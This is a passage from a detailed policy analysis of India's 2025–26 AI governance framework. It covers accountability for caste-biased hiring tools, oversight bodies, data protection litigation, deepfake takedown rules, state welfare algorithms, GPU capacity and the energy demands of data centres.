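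The government's reasoning is also partly circular. The committee cited "the current assessment of risks" when it rejected a separate law, but it also said India needs to collect empirical data on AI harms and proposed the incident database to do so. It therefore judged the risks before it had the evidence. It then made reporting voluntary, even though the companies that cause the most harm have the least reason to report it.

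### A hiring tool that ranks applicants by surname

Haksar cites a *Times of India* report in which GPT-4 assigned professional jobs to Usha Bansal and manual ones to Pinki Ahirwar. This shows that the model had learned to associate surnames with status, but not how often this happens or whether it would change the ranking of two real applications. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about newer models. The newspaper called Bansal a Brahmin name, but it is more typical of the Agrawals, a merchant community.

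A fair test of a recruitment tool would use many pairs of CVs that are identical except for the surname, with one Dalit surname in each pair. If the CVs with Dalit surnames consistently ranked lower, the tool would be biased. Such bias is a realistic risk. Singal recalls that Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool in 2018 because years of data skewed towards men had made it biased against women.

Suppose a private company in Pune uses a tool like this, built by a software vendor on another company's language model, and the tool ranks a well-qualified Dalit applicant too low to get an interview.

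The annexe to the guidelines lists four laws for discrimination by AI recruitment tools, but only the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989, addresses caste. The others are the disability and transgender rights laws and the Code on Wages, which deals with discrimination by sex. The 1989 Act makes it an offence for someone outside the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes to obstruct a member of these groups from taking a job that is open to others. The Protection of Civil Rights Act, 1955, which the committee did not list, also punishes keeping people out of jobs on the ground of untouchability.

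The law does impose a duty, but it fits this case poorly. Lawmakers had in mind people who shut Dalits out, and it is not clear that a low score from a statistical model counts as obstruction. The constitutional guarantees of equality in employment apply to the state, so an applicant to a government department would have a stronger case. India has no general statute under which a rejected applicant can sue a private employer for caste discrimination. None of the four laws in the annexe requires the company to test the tool for caste bias.

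It is just as hard to say who owes the duty. The employer made the decision but may never have seen how the tool worked. The vendor may have tested for bias against women without thinking about caste. The model's developer may not have known that anyone was using it for recruitment. The committee proposed graded liability for this situation, but without a standard of care all three can say they were reasonably careful. Section 79 is little help to anyone here because the applicant's complaint is about a ranking, not content that a third party posted.

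The police can investigate an offence under the 1989 Act. The National Commission for Scheduled Castes can inquire into a complaint and summon documents, but it can only make recommendations. If the employer were a bank, the Reserve Bank might look into the case. Most employers have no sectoral regulator, and the guidelines' list of responsible institutions leaves out the labour ministry. The data protection authority could examine whether the company had used the applicant's data lawfully, but a company can process data lawfully and still produce a biased ranking.

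The criminal penalty is six months to five years in prison and a fine. Its severity makes it less useful, since a court is unlikely to imprison a recruitment manager for trusting software, and the prosecution would have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The remedy also fits the harm badly, because victims of offences under the Act can receive relief payments from the state, but the applicant mainly wants a fair second look at the application.

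All of this assumes that applicants know what happened, but most rejected candidates never learn that software ranked them, let alone that their surname affected the ranking. Companies could check for this bias with existing voluntary tools, such as the fairness standard from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre. They could also hide surnames from the model, although a home village or a scholarship may reveal caste too. A short binding rule could require employers to tell applicants about automated ranking, test the tool with changed surnames and keep the results. That would close most of the accountability gap without a comprehensive AI law.

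### The European Union and South Korea

Haksar contrasts India's approach with the European Union's AI Act, which classifies recruitment tools as high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Authorities can demand documents and fine violators up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A person affected can complain to an authority and, in many high-risk cases, ask for an explanation of the decision.

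The EU AI Act is weaker on remedies, since it does not itself give victims a right to compensation. It has also proved hard to implement on time. Its high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act therefore shows what an AI law can contain, but it offers less evidence of how well one works.

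South Korea chose a lighter law. Its Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI, including hiring systems. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large company could easily afford, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. But the Korean example weakens the Indian committee's suggestion that the alternative to voluntary measures is a compliance-heavy regime, because it shows that a government can make a few duties binding and keep the penalties small.

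### The oversight bodies

The guidelines' main new institution was to be the AI Governance Group. The Press Information Bureau wrote on 15 February 2026 of India "establishing" it, but the group did not yet exist. When Haksar complained that few experts had explained what it would do, it had a list of proposed functions and no members. MeitY set it up two months later, on 13 April, through MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a two-page order. The new name was not the only change:

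| | November 2025 proposal | April 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for Electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments | Electronics and IT, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | Electronics and IT, Economic Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications |
| Regulators and similar bodies | Telecoms, competition, data protection, banking, securities, medical research, universities | None |
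| Others | NITI Aayog, Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | NITI Aayog, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, National Security Council Secretariat |

The most important omission is that no sectoral regulator has a seat on the body that coordinates the policy, even though the government's argument depends on those regulators enforcing existing law. The smaller group may reach decisions faster and can presumably invite regulators to meetings, but the order does not require it to invite them.

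The group took over the functions that the drafting committee had proposed, including issuing guidelines "to ensure that firms are held accountable for compliance with local laws". It also gained economic tasks: drawing up a ten-year plan for deploying AI, sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and assessing the effect on jobs. The labour ministry is not a member, which is odd given the work on jobs. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* traces the group to both the guidelines and the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy. This dual origin probably explains the added economic tasks.

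The group's functions do not include investigating companies, punishing them or hearing complaints. It is a policy committee and should not be counted as the authority needed for accountability. Its remit could also create a conflict of interest, because the same ministers are responsible for promoting AI and deciding which uses should wait.

MeitY created the group by executive decision, so the government can change its members or abolish it without a vote. The order does not mention Parliament or require the group to publish minutes or an annual report. Members of Parliament can still question the chair, who is a minister, about the group's work. This makes the group easier to hold to account than one under the Principal Scientific Adviser, who does not sit in Parliament, but questions produce uneven results. When MeitY had to answer whether any independent audit bodies monitored AI systems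 that process personal data, Prasada replied to all four parts of the question together and began with the government's general aim of a safe and accountable cyberspace.

The expert committee that advises the group (News On AIR, *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG*, 2026) has a similar problem with independence. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), issued on the same day, makes the ministry's secretary the committee's chair. The secretary is also the group's convener, and so leads the experts and then helps to receive their advice. The drafting committee had also wanted experts in law and national security, but the order, which includes two professors and three industry bodies, reserves no seat for them.

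The group could still matter if it changes the law. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported, within about two weeks of the group's creation, that officials expected it to push for a unified framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India. One official said AI raised different problems from those the internet rules address, and that its developers "must be held accountable". These views differed greatly from the government's position in December.

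### The missing timetable

The committee set one loose deadline. After listing its voluntary accountability mechanisms, it wrote that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance and gave a period of 9 to 12 months. If that period began at publication, it ended between 5 August and 5 November 2026.

There is no sign of a schedule in the April orders or in EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), which describes the ministry's plans in late October. Even if MeitY never published one, it would not have broken a promise, because the committee wrote "may" and left it unclear whether the months apply to publishing the schedule or to complying with it. A schedule would also have been hard to enforce, since its measures were voluntary.

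Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported on 8 October that the promised paper would be the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework. On 23 October, Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI now warranted a law. Companies therefore had good reason to delay spending on voluntary audits until they knew which ones would become compulsory.

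## Reliance on existing data and internet laws

The government's argument that existing laws suffice depends on how well those laws protect people. The Federal argues that two of them, the DPDP Act and the IT Rules, raise "uncomfortable questions" about a framework meant to put citizens first.

Critics object to the existing laws on two grounds, often together. They say the laws leave gaps that let companies misuse personal data with few consequences, and that the laws give the state too much power to collect data, withhold information and remove speech. The remedies for these problems can conflict, because a stricter law could close the gaps but also give officials more control over companies and their users.

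### What the DPDP Act requires of companies

The DPDP Act covers digital personal data. Companies and public bodies that process such data must normally tell people what they want it for and get their consent. They must also keep the data secure, report breaches and erase data they no longer need. A Data Protection Board can fine violators up to 2.5 billion rupees.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The first parts of the Act, which set up the Board and changed the right to information, took effect in mid-November 2025, about a week after the guidelines came out. The main duties on companies start 18 months later, in May 2027. Companies did not yet have to comply with those duties when the drafting committee cited the Act as protection against training AI on personal data without consent.

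The Act will leave gaps even then. It does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, such as a blog post under the writer's own name, and AI developers collect a lot of training data from public web pages. It also gives no compensation to people whose data a company mishandles. One group of petitioners complains about this in the Supreme Court case summarised in Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI*. Another petition objects that the Board can impose a penalty only for a "significant" breach, a word that neither the Act nor its rules define.

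### Exemptions for the state, and the right to information

The Act gives the state more latitude. Section 17 lifts many of the duties when an agency processes data to prevent or investigate offences, and lets the central government exempt whole agencies on grounds such as national security and public order. Section 36 lets the central government require companies to hand over information. According to Fox Mandal, the petitioners object that this power has no stated limit and no route of appeal. The government can also forbid a company from telling the people concerned if it thinks disclosure would affect India's sovereignty and integrity. These provisions, too, start in May 2027, so the petitioners are challenging powers that the government has not yet used.

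The change to the Right to Information Act, 2005 (RTI Act) already applies. That law lets citizens demand records from public authorities. Previously, officials could withhold personal information if it had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if disclosing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, but they had to consider whether the larger public interest justified releasing it. They also could not deny a citizen anything they could not deny to Parliament. The DPDP Act reduced the exemption to "information which relates to personal information".

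An exemption in the RTI Act removes the obligation to disclose, but Section 8(2) still allows officials to release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. Critics who describe the amendment as a ban on disclosure, as they often do, therefore slightly overstate its effect. The petitioners reply that Section 8(2) does not save the amendment. The amendment does give officials who want to withhold information an easier ground for refusal than before.

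For AI, the effect is limited. A reporter can still ask what a state paid for a welfare algorithm and how often it makes mistakes, because neither answer is personal information. But to check the official error rate, the reporter would need the names of the households that the algorithm removed from a ration list, and those are much harder to get.

### The Supreme Court case

The challenge to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act reached the Supreme Court on 16 February 2026, the day the summit opened. Three judges led by Chief Justice Surya Kant asked the government to respond and referred the petitions to a larger bench, according to Jain's *'Some Creases To Be Ironed Out,' Supreme Court Refers Pleas* (2026). They refused to suspend the Act in the meantime. The court said it would "not thwart a regime introduced by Parliament unless we hear the case", according to Rediff's *SC to hear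 pleas against Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2026).

Despite the referral, a three-judge bench was still hearing the case on 7 August. Prashant Bhushan, one of the petitioners' lawyers, argued that the court had already settled the balance between privacy and information in a 2020 judgment. He added that Parliament had used a law on digital data to restrict access to paper records as well. Roy reported in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether a blanket bar could be proportionate, but also observed that the state seemed to have taken a more cautious approach to privacy. The government had not yet filed its written reply.

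On 27 October the court heard a petition from an association of 21 digital news publishers, including companies in the Ambani and Adani business groups (Roy and Chatterjee, 2026, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*). The publishers object that the Act has no exemption for journalism. A reporter investigating a politician might have to notify the politician, ask for consent and later erase the material. The judges again refused to grant a stay before hearing the government. They listed the matter for 17 November with the pending petitions (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law*), and there is no sign of a judgment since.

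The petitions have not suspended any part of the Act, so The Federal's point is about legal uncertainty. Some of the petitions would also leave the gaps in place even if they succeeded, because restoring the old RTI exemption and striking down the state's exemptions would not change companies' duties.

The petitioners say that the central government dominates the committee that selects the Board's members, according to Supreme Court Observer's case page, *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*. This complaint affects both claims because a Board that depends on the government may be reluctant to rule against a ministry, and perhaps also against a company that the government is courting.

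### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

MeitY amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February, the last day of the summit. According to SCC Online (2026), a legal news service, the new definition of "synthetically generated information" covers computer-generated or computer-altered audio, images and video that appear real and depict a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take for the real thing. Routine editing, translation and good-faith teaching or research material fall outside the definition, as long as nobody creates a false document.

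Services that let people generate synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures to block unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and deceptive depictions of real people. They must label lawful synthetic content and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool used. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer and label the content if it is.

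MeitY had consulted on a much broader definition in October 2025 that could have covered ordinary photo filters. It narrowed the text after civil society groups warned about the effect on art, satire and journalism. The final version still does not expressly exempt any of the three, according to *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), a report published before the summit by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation. Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026) illustrates the privacy problem with the example of a whistleblower who redacts a document with an AI tool and could leave a permanent digital trace in the file.

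The amendment also shortened several deadlines. The Federal describes a cut "from the earlier 24-36 hours to three hours", which merges two separate limits. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, lists them:

| Trigger | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court or government order to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual material or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
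| Other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |

The three-hour removal limit applies to all unlawful content (Outlook Business, *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content*, 2026), so an official can use it against a typed post or a genuine recording.

### One takedown order, step by step

Suppose someone posts an Instagram video in which a state health minister appears to admit that hospitals bought fake medicines, and the minister's office says the video is a deepfake.

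1. An authorised official decides that the video breaks a law, such as the ban on forged electronic records. Since 15 November 2025 only senior officials can issue these orders, and they must give the legal basis and the exact web address.
2. Meta, which owns Instagram, receives the order at 9 p.m. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, a formal order of this kind gives a platform "actual knowledge" that content is unlawful. Meta has until midnight.
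3. Meta's staff check that the order is valid. If they have time, they try to find out whether the video is fake. The minister may really have said it, and no judge has looked at the question.
4. Meta removes the video or refuses. If it refuses, it risks losing its immunity under Section 79 for that video.
5. The person who posted the video finds that it has gone. They can complain to Meta or go to a High Court, but by the time a court rules the public may have lost interest.

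At the fourth step, Meta has a strong reason to comply even if it has doubts, because refusing puts its immunity at risk, while removing a lawful video usually doesn't. In an Outlook Business interview about a later dispute, the lawyer Aparna Gaur said that wrongly restricting one video would not by itself end Meta's protection. That dispute concerned a video of Prime Minister Modi, which Meta restored on 28 July 2026 after removing it "in error", according to Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire*. The government then questioned the company's immunity, a consequence few ordinary users could bring about after a mistaken removal.

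The new rules require a platform to act quickly on unlawful synthetic content even without an order, if it learns of the content from a complaint or from its own systems. This helps victims who cannot persuade an official to intervene, but it also makes the platform decide what is unlawful.

### Meta's objection and the case for speed

Rob Sherman, Meta's head of AI policy, objected to the three-hour takedown deadline during the summit. "Operationally, three hours is going to be really challenging," he told reporters, according to TelecomLive's *Meta calls three-hour takedown deadline unrealistic*, though he said the company would obey the law. The Federal reports that he also warned of misuse and of the difficulty of checking whether an order is valid. Meta has a commercial interest in lighter rules, and it could hire more reviewers. But more reviewers would not settle a disputed fact within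 three hours, and a smaller platform may have nobody on duty when an order arrives.

The government's case rests on how quickly deepfakes spread. A fake video of a candidate can do damage well within 36 hours, and each hour an intimate image stays online gives people more time to save and repost it. The government can also cite the safeguards it had already added for removal orders. Its Digital India programme says these make removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable".

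Its argument is strongest for intimate images and weakest for political videos. A reviewer can usually recognise an intimate image without investigating, and a mistaken removal does the public little harm. The facts in a political video are harder to check, and a wrongful removal could affect an election. The rules give platforms three hours to remove political videos and two to remove intimate images, but these differences would justify a much larger gap.

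Experts who spoke to DW doubted that the rules would have much effect, since AI content can spread before it is taken down. Later in the year, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised to the Indian government after the company's automated moderation failed to stop deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to OECD's *Meta CEO Apologizes to Indian Government for AI Failures in Content Moderation* (2026). The failure weakens the case for leaving Meta to moderate content without outside pressure. But it also gives some support to the experts' doubts, because responding faster to official orders doesn't help with material that nobody has detected.

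### The state's own use of AI

The joint report focuses more on the state than The Federal does. It is a desk study of government documents, court cases, news investigations and academic research, and describes itself as a "bird's-eye overview". It is good evidence that these problems exist, but it involved no testing of systems and does not estimate how common the harms are. Because it is the work of two advocacy groups, it concentrates on failures.

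The paper describes a wide range of systems with no independent oversight. For almost a decade, Delhi's police have used software to predict crime hotspots, and a study from 2017 to 2019 found that the input data reflected biases of caste, religion and class. Since July 2025, pregnant women and mothers of young children have had to pass a facial recognition check to collect certain food rations. Childcare workers report that the app fails in poor light and that the phone number it needs may belong to a male relative. In Haryana, officials relied on a family database that wrongly listed some living pensioners as dead.

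Maharashtra's planned tool for screening suspected illegal immigrants by their speech is the most worrying example. The state's chief minister said it had reached 60 per cent accuracy and would reach 100 per cent within months. Linguists doubt such a tool can work, because people on both sides of the India-Bangladesh border speak overlapping Bengali dialects. Suppose police screen 1,000 people, 50 of them foreigners, and the tool is right 60 per cent of the time for each group. It would flag 30 foreigners and 380 Indians, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be citizens.

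The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation blame part of this on the guidelines because they recommend no independent oversight of AI in welfare or policing. The two groups want the government to ban predictive policing and mass facial recognition, and to require audits and human review of AI in public services.

### Telangana's welfare system

The southern Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which combines records from several government departments to check who qualifies for welfare. Such systems must work out which records belong to the same person. If the software merges the records of a labourer and a car owner with the same name, the labourer appears too rich for subsidised food.

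The joint report cites an investigation which found that such errors in Samagra Vedika had deprived people below the poverty line of their food rations. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* cites the organisation's 2024 research, which documented that automation in Telangana excluded "thousands" of people from food, income and housing support. That figure is too vague to yield an error rate. Without knowing how many people the state removed correctly, nobody can tell whether the system needed repairs or should never have been used.

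Under India's food security law, people who lost their rations could complain to district grievance officers and state food commissions, and they could also ask a High Court to review the state's decision. But the joint report found that people often did not know an algorithm was involved, and that they had to prove their own eligibility. A family that has just lost its food subsidy would also struggle to hire a lawyer to challenge the database.

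The guidelines came too late for these families and would probably have changed little. They recommend human oversight and an accessible grievance channel, which would have been useful, but Telangana's government could have ignored that advice. The proposed incident database would have recorded a wrongful exclusion without restoring anyone's rations. The guidelines also encourage officials to build AI on public digital systems such as Aadhaar, which could spread this type of data matching before anyone fixes its flaws.

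The DPDP Act may help more. From May 2027, anyone who uses personal data to make a decision about a person must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. That duty covers a state welfare department unless an exemption applies, and a merged record would seem to breach it. The critics are right about the missing safeguards in this case, but the Act, which they distrust, contains a data-quality rule that the guidelines lack. The Board could fine the department, but the family would get no compensation under the Act.

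### Binding rules for online speech, voluntary ones for AI

Critics find it ironic that the government preferred voluntary measures in its AI framework but gave platforms ten days' notice of binding rules on what people post. The joint report contrasts the government's generally hands-off approach with its "direct and interventionist" approach to synthetic content.

The synthetic content rules also regulate AI tools, which weakens the contrast. A company that offers an image generator in India must block some outputs and mark others, whether or not anyone posts them on social media. Some lawyers doubt that the IT Act allows MeitY to treat such a company as an intermediary, but the rule is in force. Some of the regulated content is also not the kind of speech that free-speech campaigners usually defend. Few of them would object to a duty to block sexual images of children.

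But the rules cover only audio, images and video, not the text of a chatbot's answer, a recruitment tool's ranking, a police force's prediction or a welfare system's decision to cancel a ration card. The critics are largely right about those uses. General laws apply, but no binding AI-specific rule requires testing, an explanation or an independent audit.

The government's decision to target deepfakes is understandable, since they were already causing visible harm and platforms already had a takedown procedure. Critics also suspect a political motive. In early 2024 a minister said that Google's Gemini chatbot had broken the IT Rules with its answer to a question about whether Modi was a fascist. On 1 March MeitY told platforms to get explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models. After companies protested, it dropped the demand and asked for warning labels instead.

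Enforcement may also depend on who made the content. About a week before the summit, the BJP's Assam unit posted an AI-generated video showing the state's chief minister shooting at two visibly Muslim men. The party deleted it after widespread criticism. Under the new rules, a court or officials in Delhi or Assam could order the removal of a similar video, but the officials would be acting against their own governing party. They would have more reason to order the removal of an opposition party's satire, which would be subject to the same deadline.

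In March 2026 the government proposed to go further, publishing draft changes to the IT Rules meant to strengthen platforms' compliance with MeitY's advisories and directions. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) set a deadline of 14 April for responses. The legal force of those advisories is disputed. If the government adopted the draft and the courts upheld it, MeitY could impose something like its 2024 permission requirement without writing a new rule each time.

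## Gaps in computing, energy and regulatory capacity

Laws need people who can enforce them, and the government's plan for AI also needs hardware and power. The critics tend to call all of this infrastructure, but they mean three different things:

1. Computing: graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and the Indian models trained on them.
2. Energy and water: the electricity that data centres run on and the water that cools many of them.
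3. Supervision: the ability of regulators, ministries, hospitals and schools to judge an AI system before they use it and to notice when it goes wrong.

Narrowing one of these gaps can widen another. New data centres add computing power but increase demand for electricity, and cheap computing lets public bodies adopt AI faster than they learn to check it.

### The IndiaAI Mission's money

In March 2024 the Cabinet approved Rs 10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion at the time) for the IndiaAI Mission over five years. Computing has the largest share, at Rs 4,563 crore, according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission*.

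The India AI Mission's agency had received Rs 401 crore, or 3.9 per cent of the mission's total funding, by 9 February 2026, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng, a personal website that compiles official figures on the programme. *India AI Mission* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru policy think tank, notes that the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of its total funding by March 2027, three years into a five-year programme.

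Low spending does not by itself prove failure. The mission signs up private cloud companies, which buy most of the GPUs, and pays part of the bill when an approved start-up, researcher or public body rents them. If few of them rent GPUs, the government spends little.

### GPUs without enough users

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* count 38,231 subsidised GPUs at the end of August 2025. They also mention a secure cluster, then under construction, for 3,000 newer GPUs reserved for "sovereign and strategic applications". The government repeated the 38,231 figure to Parliament in March 2026 (IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026)). The latest bidding round, in October, should add 10,000. That would still leave the IndiaAI Mission with less than half of the 100,000 GPUs that the Press Information Bureau gave as the target in its February backgrounder, also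 titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*.

Most of the existing GPUs have gone unused. veda.ng cites an Economic Times report on a letter from the mission to its suppliers, who had committed 33,099 GPUs. The mission had assigned 12,638 of these, and users were running 7,418. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

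The government advertises a rate of about Rs 65 an hour per chip, but Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training models, costs about Rs 140 an hour before the subsidy. If the IndiaAI Mission pays 40 per cent, a start-up that rents 100 H100s for a month still owes about Rs 6 million.

"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore plans to let suppliers sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the latest round, it will also buy five years of GPU time and allocate it as people apply. This moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the taxpayer.

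Three months earlier, Vaishnaw had promised industry leaders more computing capacity, calling it "the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a company training a large model needs thousands of GPUs in one place, joined by a very fast network, and may not be able to use spare chips scattered among 14 suppliers.

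### How far India is from the frontier

By mid-2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at its Colossus complex in Memphis, which it built to train its own models. The largest clusters have grown since, so a comparison with Colossus flatters India:

| Indian resource | GPUs | Share of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All subsidised GPUs, March 2026 | 38,231 | 19% |
| Subsidised GPUs in use, early 2026 | 7,418 | 3.7% |
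| Reported allocation to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up | 4,096 | 2% |
| Planned secure cluster | 3,000 | 1.5% |

Counting chips is a crude measure because the Indian total mixes H100s with much weaker models. Another measure is GPU hours. By August 2026 the government had sanctioned 9.3 million of them for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Colossus at its 2025 size could supply that in two days. The total apparently leaves out some of the companies building large models, because Sarvam's support alone, which veda.ng reports as 4,096 GPUs for six months, would come to about 18 million hours. Colossus could supply that in less than four days.

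In March 2025 the Press Information Bureau made a more flattering comparison, writing that the mission's first 18,693 GPUs gave India nearly nine times the capacity of DeepSeek, the Chinese open-source model. The bureau was probably comparing a whole national programme with the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek had reported using for the final training of one model. DeepSeek's example also weakens the argument that India mainly lacks chips, because Sarvam received twice as many, and slightly better ones. DeepSeek also had experienced engineers, plenty of data and money for failed experiments.

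Private companies may narrow the hardware gap faster than the government. Yotta, an Indian data centre company that supplies the mission, plans to order 95,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). That is about two and a half times the mission's total.

### "A bystander in the two-horse race"

The Federal quotes The Economist's description of India as "a bystander in the two-horse race to develop frontier models", behind the United States and China. The description still holds for frontier models, since the strongest come from American companies and the best that anyone can download come from China.

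India has several foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt, so The Federal goes too far when it warns of India relying on foreign firms "without its own foundational models". The same page links to a profile of Sarvam as the summit's "rockstar". ANI lists Sarvam's models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI. The mission has chosen 20 proposals for support, and the applicants keep the intellectual property.

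These models show that Indian teams can train useful systems, but not that they can match the leaders. DeepSeek's V3 already had 671 billion parameters in December 2024. But size is a poor measure of quality, and a smaller model may serve a Tamil-speaking farmer better than a larger one trained mostly on English.

The Economist also expected India to make lower-grade chips at best and import the good ones. The government wants to do better, and in July 2026 the Cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for a second chip programme (Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026)). That is twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. But the largest plant approved under the first programme, Tata's at Dholera in Gujarat, will make chips several generations behind those in AI data centres. The government is still finalising its roadmap for an Indian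 GPU.

The government's best reply is that India is competing to apply AI rather than to develop the most advanced systems. Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports the government's plan to expand the use of AI in farming, healthcare and education. Prasada, the junior minister, also cited a Stanford ranking that puts India third in the world for AI "vibrancy". That ranking measures a country's whole AI sector, including research and skills, so India can rank third even if it plays no real part in developing the most advanced systems.

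### Who can switch it off?

The Federal's concern about dependence is that a foreign company or government might withdraw access during a conflict. This happened on a small scale in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court.

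India's exposure to a foreign cut-off depends on what it imports. The ministry has said that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. If exports stopped, Indian data centres could keep running their existing chips but could not expand or easily replace them. A company that rents a model over the internet could lose access the same day, but nobody can take back a model that an Indian hospital has downloaded and runs on its own machines. A government worried about a sudden cut-off could therefore protect essential services fairly cheaply by making sure each can switch to a downloaded model.

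The summit brought more investment but did little to reduce India's dependence on foreign companies. Vision IAS's *India is rewriting rules of AI governance* (2026), a coaching company's summary of a newspaper article, lists $17.5 billion in investment for India from Microsoft and $15 billion from Google, and a government goal of $200 billion in AI infrastructure within two years. More computing hardware in India would give Indian courts and officials more leverage over its owners, but foreign companies would still own much of it and control the software.

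Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, sees India retreating from years of official talk about data sovereignty. India sought money from companies it had criticised, and during the summit it joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement to secure supplies of critical minerals. The agreement could make American chips easier to get, a sensible aim for a country that cannot make its own, but it would also make India more dependent on American goodwill.

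### Electricity, coal and water

The Federal calls the burden of data centres on India's energy and water "huge", but neither of the two statistics it gives measures that burden. The first, that India depends on coal for 72 per cent of its electricity, is about right as a share of the power generated. (Coal's share of installed capacity is below half, but solar panels and wind turbines stand idle much of the time.) This reliance on coal means that a data centre on the Indian grid causes more emissions than one in, say, France.

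The second statistic is that 23 of the 25 most polluted cities in a "2026 AQI ranking" are Indian. The Federal does not name the publisher, and a ranking for 2026 that came out by February could cover only a few winter weeks, when smog in northern India is at its worst. In the Swiss company IQAir's ranking for all of 2024, 13 of the 20 most polluted cities were Indian. Traffic, crop burning, industry and household fires cause far more of this pollution than data centres do.

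The capacity of the data centres themselves is better evidence. In *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), the Press Information Bureau (PIB) cites industry estimates that capacity is about 1,280 megawatts, and a projection that it will grow four to five times by 2030. Running at full capacity all year, 1,280 megawatts would use 11 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the electricity India generates. The 2030 projection would use 45 to 56 terawatt-hours, about 3 per cent of today's generation. These figures are rough, because data centres rarely run at full capacity but cooling adds to their consumption.

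"Huge" is therefore an exaggeration for the country as a whole, though it may be fair for particular places, because data centres cluster. Google plans a gigawatt-scale campus at Visakhapatnam in Andhra Pradesh, which alone could come close to the present national total.

Data centres' water use is also small nationally but can matter locally. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, an often-quoted industry average, India's data centres would use about 55 million litres a day now and 220 to 280 million by 2030. Mumbai alone supplies nearly 4,000 million litres a day. But Chennai, another centre of the industry, almost ran out of water in 2019, and a few large campuses there would matter in a dry year. Operators can choose closed cooling systems, which use less water but usually more electricity.

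The seventh sutra encourages smaller, "lightweight" models. That could help a little, but it is advice for model developers, and data centre companies decide where to build their facilities and how to cool them. None of the five recommendations in the guidelines' infrastructure chapter mentions electricity or water. *Tax holidays for foreign data centres is not in public interest*, from the anti-privatisation campaign AIFAP, complains that the environment ministry has no framework for assessing each data centre project. This criticism is more useful than The Federal's because it identifies something the government could fix.

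### The tax holiday until 2047

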